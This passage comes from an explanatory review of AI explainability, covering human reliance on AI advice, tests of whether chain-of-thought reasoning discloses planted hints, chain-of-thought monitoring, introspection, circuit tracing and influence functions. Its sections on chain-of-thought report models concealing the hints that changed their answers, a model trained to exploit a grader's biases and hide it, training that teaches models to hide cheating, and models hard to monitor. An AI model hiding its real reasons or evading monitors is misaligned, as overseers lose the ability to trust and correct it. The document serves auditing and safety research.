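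Part of the benefit came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. The reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but it did when the researchers adjusted statistically for correctness across all cases. The trial is good evidence against ranked lists from a model that often errs, but weaker evidence that reasoning helps doctors catch mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the written reasoning described how the model reached its diagnosis.

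Longer explanations take more time to read, and the reasoning averaged 189 words, against 63 for the single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of the outputs and answers, the reasoning's advantage over no help shrank to 4.6 points but remained significant.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

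They tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares takes a long time, but following a coloured line is fairly quick.

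When people received the same route as a list of directions such as "left, left, up", they accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people with no explanation. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. These results suggest that people defer to AI partly because the effort of checking can outweigh what they stand to gain, and not only because an explanation makes them trust it.

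A highlighted route that ran through a wall showed that the AI's answer was wrong, but in Jabbour's trial a heat map centred on the bones showed only that the model's answer had a poor basis. The patient could have had pneumonia anyway, so the clinician still had to make the diagnosis from scratch. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about their experiment, where the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but gave participants no new evidence about the car.

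Most professional work is also harder to check than a maze. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1 percent of complex cases. Doctors can't reliably catch bad advice on such cases by comparing it with their own judgement.

Explanations can still prompt people to think again when they don't contain visible proof of an error. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, the explanation for a wrong AI prediction moved people who had already misjudged a radiology report on their own towards the correct answer. But this result seems to be less common. A meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. *When Reasoning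 looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise concludes from clinical studies that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

Designers can instead make users think before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. In their trial, the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw its prediction with a prose explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. However, final accuracy was about the same in either order. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures such as a forced wait made people less likely to accept both wrong and correct advice. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked least, so a company that relied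 on satisfaction surveys might choose a worse design.

### What different readers need

A borrower who is refused a loan needs to know which facts counted and what to correct, contest or change. The explanation has to be intelligible, as the EU's highest court requires, but the borrower doesn't have to decide whether to follow the model's advice. A patient whose doctor uses AI is in a similar position. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, many focus group participants wanted a doctor to assess the images independently rather than just check whether the AI's answer was plausible. Someone who uses an app to examine their own mole is both the patient and the decision-maker, so nobody else is there to catch a mistake.

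A doctor or loan officer has to decide, often quickly, whether the output is right in a particular case. Evidence about the case is more useful for that decision than a description of the model. The normal ranges that the heart specialists requested would let them compare a patient's results with what they already know. A loan officer could look up the payment record behind a listed reason and check whether it belongs to the applicant.

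An auditor has to find out whether the explanation is true of the model and whether the same fault recurs across many cases. The heat maps that failed to help clinicians could have been very useful for this. An auditor could put 200 of the maps side by side, notice that they kept highlighting bones, and then compare the model's predictions for patients over and under 80, without needing to diagnose anyone. Jabbour recommends this kind of validation before hospitals start using a model.

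An end-to-end audit should also test the people who use the system, because a rule that a human makes the final decision offers little protection if that person accepts most of the system's errors. An auditor could add cases with known errors to the staff's normal work and count how many they catch. The overall rate of agreement isn't enough, because if a system is right 90 percent of the time and staff agree with it 90 percent of the time, they might be accepting every correct output and rejecting every wrong one, or accepting 90 percent of both.

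## When a language model explains its own answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may omit a fact that changed the answer, but it reads like an account of how the model reached that answer, and researchers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, in a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

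*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with participants in psychology experiments, described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, who confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer, a researcher can add an influence on purpose. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They put cues into questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

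Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again, each with a hint pointing to an option it didn't choose the first time. It switches to the hinted option 40 times, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25 percent.

Some of the 40 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the researcher also repeats the questions without the hint, and the model switches to the same options 4 times. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology to correct for this:

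R = (p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is how often the model picks the hinted option with the hint, and p0 is how often it picks that option without the hint. In the example, R is (0.40 − 0.04)/0.40 = 0.90, so the hint influenced at least 90 percent of the 40 answers. Dividing the 25 percent by 0.90 gives a corrected disclosure rate of 28 percent. The true rate may be lower, because the hint may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it.

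The calculation can show that a model's explanations often leave something out. But it can't identify which of the 40 answers the hint influenced, so it can't show that the explanation given to a particular person was incomplete.

### How often models disclose the hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six types of hint:

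- Sycophancy: a user or an expert suggests an answer.
- Consistency: the conversation shows the model having already given that answer.
- Visual pattern: a mark appears next to the right option in a series of examples, and next to the hinted option in the real question.
- Metadata: data attached to the question include an answer.
- Grader hacking: the prompt contains code that appears to score the question and reveals which answer it accepts.
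- Unethical information: the prompt presents the answer as the result of unauthorised access to a system.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hints tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. In another experiment, the Anthropic team rewarded models in training for answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints more but disclosed doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

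Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5 percent, and sycophancy hints, at 53.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

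These rates are mostly higher than the Anthropic team's, but part of the difference may come from how researchers judge whether a text discloses a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A hint's content can matter even more. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

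A 2026 experiment by Dhoot included newer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints to wrong options without mentioning the hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose those options when given no hint. For two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, the difference was only 3 points. A small difference can mean that a model mentions the hints or that it ignores them, so Dhoot also measured the share of followed hints that each model didn't mention. This share was highest for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often, but its share was about average.

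Company reports from September 2026 don't suggest that reasoning text is becoming more informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither finding measures how often models disclose hints. Some models disclose them much more often than the two that Anthropic tested in 2025, but there is no clear upward trend across the industry.

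### Reasons written before and after the answer

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model processes its earlier text as it generates each new word. Researchers can check whether it does by changing the reasoning. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and recorded whether the answer changed. The results varied considerably between tasks. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence from internal activations that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if they were still working it out.

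An explanation that a user requests after the answer can't have influenced it. The explanation may still be correct, but the model can also produce a plausible justification from the question and answer alone, as an outside observer could. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that denied seeing any hint in a question while demonstrably using it. Researchers who examined models' computation directly have found that models can also misdescribe how they do calculations.

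Many products hide some or all of the model's reasoning from users. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the visible answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in the answer. The figures don't fully support this, because a keyword can appear in reasoning that rejects the hint, and answers may leave out many other details.

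Several recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary can omit a cause that the full reasoning mentions. Suppose a model's full reasoning mentions a hint in 60 of 100 cases, and the summaries keep half of those mentions. A reader will see the hint in 30 cases and can't tell that the model also mentioned it in another 30. An auditor who tests only the summaries is therefore testing the model and the summariser together.

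### When the model can't answer without reasoning

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that this explains most of the failures. With an easy hint, the model can reach its answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. If the hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to write them down, where a reader can see them.

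Dhoot's experiment supports this. One of the harder hints gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing the sum by four, with letters standing for numbers starting at A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hint points to C. Every model followed simple hints silently at least slightly more often than the baseline. With hard hints, the largest difference from the baseline for any model was 5 points, and models that did follow the hint usually wrote out the decoding. However, the experiment can't distinguish a model that is unable to use a hard hint silently from one that is less inclined to.

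METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) has the most extensive evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first replaced the original test's multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, and kept only those a model had failed on all ten attempts. In the original test, a model could get a question right by guessing, or on a second attempt, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had used the clue.

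METR gave three models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, clues that they couldn't work out without written reasoning. Of 21,272 answers, it found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

This is a looser standard than disclosure. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. The explanation is false, but METR counts it as faithful in a relaxed sense because the calculation is visible. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they failed fairly often, even on hard clues. Models otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more.

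Reasoning text can also help an auditor catch a model that hides its use of a clue. METR asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to read the reasoning and decide whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the answers that relied on one and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. These false alarms could still be a problem if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of them, along with about 376 answers that did not.

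### Influences that need no working out

Bürger and colleagues show that a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave an important influence out of that reasoning. They asked small open models to make difficult classifications, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and generated at least 1,000 answers with and without that fact. To ensure the reasoning was necessary, they used only cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning.

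For one model, Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses in these cases. The record's field about thyroxine, a thyroid medicine, influenced at least 24 percent. The model's reasoning almost never listed either as a factor.

Bürger and colleagues then let the model reason without the patient's sex and added it only after the model had reached an answer. Adding it this late had about 7 percent of the usual effect, and adding the thyroxine field late had about 14 percent. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning rather than a separate adjustment at the end. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that hidden information can bias the many choices a model makes as it reasons, such as which consideration to raise next, while every sentence remains plausible.

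These results are compatible with METR's because a model has to work out what a coded clue means, but a patient's sex can influence it without it working anything out. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to be reliable when the influence takes many consecutive steps to process. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Discrimination is harder for an auditor to detect. A language model that screens job applicants could favour men in the same diffuse way, and its reasoning might mention only their experience, so reading it wouldn't be enough. The auditor could change the applicant's recorded sex and generate the answer many times, much as the reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

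*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model might look for arguments in favour of a professor's suggestion and then base its answer on them. If it reported only those arguments, its explanation would be incomplete but not false. This is a good reason not to treat a disclosure rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. But a patient who asks whether her sex affected a diagnosis needs to know that, even if the rest of the explanation is accurate.

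*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes another measure, which doesn't use hints. A language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. A high score means that the written reasoning is enough to reach the answer, but something it leaves out may still have influenced the model.

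### Training that changes the reasoning

Developers train many models by rewarding good outputs. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on programming tasks and admits it in its reasoning. If the developer penalises those admissions, the model can increase its reward either by not cheating or by not admitting it. An auditor who reads the reasoning afterwards sees the same improvement in both cases.

Anthropic (2025) said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the chain of thought. A developer can do so by accident, however. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the code that calculated rewards for a later model had access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning cases, and Anthropic was unsure how much this had affected the model. An outside auditor would need training records to find such an error, since it might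 not be obvious from the text.

Besides the risk from penalising the reasoning, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists risks from training a model to shorten its reasoning and from training it on certain artificial documents. The paper proposes an extra stage of training that increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much the reasoning helps to predict what the model does. In three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, this extra training restored most or all of what had been lost. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

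High mutual information doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. A model could consistently write one irrelevant phrase before approving a loan and another before refusing it, which would reveal the decision but not the reasons for it. A developer who used this training would still need to test whether people can understand the reasoning and whether it mentions known influences on the decision.

### Training models to describe themselves

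Some researchers train models to report their own workings accurately. The difficulty, again, is knowing whether a report is correct. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a solution by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights and then asked the models what the weights were. For example, a model might learn to count an applicant's savings twice as much as their income. Because the weights are random, the model can't guess them from common sense. The models reported the weights accurately, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that training can develop this ability.

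Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did, though both had the same information about it. But in other tests, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than another model's judgements did. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

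A model may also learn to make decisions before it learns to explain them accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that a model's explanations remained unfaithful long after it had learned to make the decisions, then improved suddenly.

Other experiments test whether a model can report what is currently happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to Claude models' activations. The models could sometimes detect the change and name the concept.

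Singh and colleagues suspected that a model in such a test might notice only that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported that their activations had been altered, even when told to distinguish this from the prompt's influence. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models because outsiders lack the necessary access. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well.

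An auditor can use self-reports without settling whether they count as introspection. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train models to report behaviours they have learned, including behaviours unlike those in the training examples. If such a model reported that it favoured applicants from certain universities, an auditor could change the university on a set of applications and see whether the decisions changed. A report of no such preference would be harder to rely on, because the auditor wouldn't know which other behaviours the model had failed to report.

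## Tracing one answer inside a language model

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may leave out what produced it. Researchers can instead examine the computation behind the answer, or look for the training data that taught the model to give it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws a graph of the computational steps that led to a single word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same or memorised a similar sentence, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

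### Features and the replacement model

A language model's activations are long lists of numbers. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one by one doesn't explain much. Researchers look for features instead. In this field, a feature is a learned direction in the activations, not an input variable such as income. Each direction gives a weighted sum of the activations that tends to rise when a certain concept is present. Suppose a model has three neurons and its "Texas" direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the neurons' values are 4, 1 and 3, the strength of the Texas feature is 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

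To find features, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to imitate part of the first. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at each word. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of every MLP:

a(k) = JumpReLU(W(k) × x(k))

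ŷ(m) = the sum over layers k up to m of D(k, m) × a(k)

Here x(k) is the list of activations that reaches layer k, and a(k) contains the strengths of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output in layer m is ŷ(m), and each feature can contribute to the imitation in its own layer and every later one. Training sets the numbers in W and D to reduce the squared difference between the imitation and the real output. It also penalises active features so that only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active for each word or word fragment.

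Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. The reconstruction error was 21.7 percent for Haiku and 11.5 percent for a smaller research model with 18 layers. On a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions, the smaller model's replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the missing amounts as "error nodes" and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

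### The graph for Dallas

With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The influence of a source s on a target t is the source's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection:

A(s, t) = a(s) × w(s, t)

The table shows how this might work for a feature that makes the model say "Austin". The numbers are invented.

| Source | Strength | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
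| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Error nodes | | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | +4.0 |

These influences add up exactly, like the contributions to an Amsterdam welfare score. But they come from the replacement model, whereas Amsterdam's came from the model that scored people.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program prunes it. The program estimates each node's influence on the answer, including influence that passes through other nodes. In the invented example, Texas supplies half of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 40 percent of the input to the final answer, the path from Texas through "say Austin" counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program adds up the values of all such paths for each node, then removes the nodes and connections with the least influence.

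The default pruning setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 percent. Stricter pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

People then have to interpret what remains. They label each feature by reading passages that activate it, and combine related features into groups called supernodes. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. That meaning is irrelevant to this prompt, but the feature still belongs in the Texas group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found that no method could produce all the groups they needed. The final diagram therefore depends partly on their judgement.

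In the diagram for this prompt, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and the word "capital" activates a group that promotes saying a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together lead to "Austin". The Dallas group also connects directly to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

### Suppressing Texas and substituting California

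The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. They decided how to label and group the features before measuring the results. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. In the invented example, changing Texas from 4 to −4 would lower the total from 4 to 0, so "say Austin" should switch off.

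The results of two suppression tests fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since the swap shouldn't produce California's capital if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin. Some substitutions with places that weren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

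These tests are less precise than the graph. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, and they often try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Their technique also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features necessarily agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

Suppressing features doesn't always change the output as expected. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one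 feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

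The method often fails when the important computation happens in attention. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature that marks text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though these can matter. Familiar names switch off Haiku's features for being unable to answer, so explaining an invented answer may require finding out why those features were inactive. When Haiku refused a garbled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

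An auditor can't conclude much from a graph that shows nothing suspicious, but a positive finding can be more useful. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in an automated grader and to conceal that it did so. One feature that represented those biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem from about 48 percent to 12 percent. However, the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, which an auditor normally wouldn't.

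### Open tools and automated reading

Researchers outside Anthropic can also use its method, which makes it easier to check. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing the graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software. Anyone can explore the graphs on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, where Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

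Training a transcoder has also become manageable for outsiders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

Other work automates the reading of attribution graphs. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model writes four or five variations on a prompt, with the same structure but different names, to help identify what each feature responds to. *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes features without human help. The paper tests this method on questions about state capitals and cites work that found similar two-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, so the Dallas result isn't unique to Claude.

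Using a language model to find the groups could save the hours of work that each graph requires. But the model has already learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, so it may tend to find a Texas group because of that rather than evidence in the graph. Questions about capitals are an easy test for the same reason. An auditor would still have to suppress the group in the original model and see whether the answer changed.

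### Shortcuts that the model doesn't take

Independent researchers have questioned whether the replacement follows the same steps as the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network built by hand to compute its result in several steps. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but skipped the intermediate step, going straight from the inputs to the result. The penalty on active features encourages this, because it can be lower for one early feature that writes to many layers than for a chain of features. The evidence that the same thing happens in real language models is preliminary.

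In the Dallas example, the criticism casts more doubt on the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the two-step path through Texas. The California test is evidence for the Texas step in Claude itself, but the shortcut might be partly a product of the transcoder.

Two competent analysts may also get different results. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this for circuit discovery, a related family of methods that look for the parts of a model responsible for a task. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, on GPT-2 small, an old model. The task was to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. A program turned each result into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

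Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 73.2 percent of pairs disagreed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. Some of the disagreement was about how many parts were involved, but 27 percent of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only results of the same size and ignored size in the statements.

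Mahale studied one model and one task and didn't test attribution graphs. But building these graphs also involves choices, including the size of the transcoder, how much to prune and how to group features. A company that submits a graph as evidence should show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

### Describing activations in sentences

A newer method produces sentences instead of a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small error:

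error = the average of |h − R(V(h))|²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the errors were 0.3 and 1, the fraction would be 0.7. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can be false even when it produces a good reconstruction, because the training score doesn't reward truth. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. For example, the verbalizer might correctly identify a passage's subject as a Korean dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims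 about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

Researchers can test some of those claims by editing the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

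In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with a model similar to the one that exploited its grader. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions identified the model's hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. It still failed in most attempts. Reading activations also takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each one.

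The descriptions have helped trace a fault to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

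### Influence functions

An attribution graph can show that Claude used a link between Texas and Austin, but not where it learned the link. The most direct way to test a training document's effect would be to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible in practice. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

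Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training would minimise:

(1/n) × the sum of L(z_i, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

The best parameters shift slightly as ε increases. If f is the logarithm of the probability that the model says "Austin", it changes at the rate:

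influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each parameter. ∇L(z, θ) shows how changing the parameters would affect the loss on the document, and ∇f(θ) shows how it would affect the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average loss change as the parameters move. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight would make "Austin" more likely.

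A model with one parameter shows how the approximation works. Suppose it learns a number from the examples 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of half the squared distance to each. Training gives the average, 5. The slope of the loss for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1, so the influence of that example on the learned number is 4. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/3, which gives an estimate of 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67. Retraining without it would give 3, the average of 2 and 4. The error is large because one example is a third of the data, and it would be tiny with thousands of examples.

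For a language model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, which it usually doesn't. In 2022 Bae and colleagues showed that influence estimates for neural networks often differ from the results of retraining. The estimates are better at predicting how a finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly on one example while its other predictions were kept nearly the same.

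In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the most influential passages often shared words with the output, while in larger ones they more often shared its theme. A passage had much less influence if the information in the answer came before the information in the prompt. "The capital of Texas is Austin" might therefore influence Claude's answer more than "Austin is the capital of Texas".

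### Exact matches with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches for matching text instead of estimating influence. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds long passages in a model's response that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the ones made of rarer words, and shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of words and word fragments in seconds because it uses a sorted index, much as a person can find a name in a telephone directory without reading every page.

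A match proves that the words were in the training data, which anyone can confirm by looking at the document, but not that the document caused the response. "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably appears in thousands of documents, and removing one would be unlikely to change the response. The institute warns against treating the matches as causes or as evidence that the response is true.

The search can also miss documents that did matter. If the model learned from one page that Dallas is in Texas and from another that Austin is the capital of Texas, no single document needs to contain both facts. A search for "Austin" would return far too many pages to help. An influence function could in principle give both pages a high score even though neither resembles the prompt, but the score would be an estimate, and few people have the compute to check it by retraining the model.

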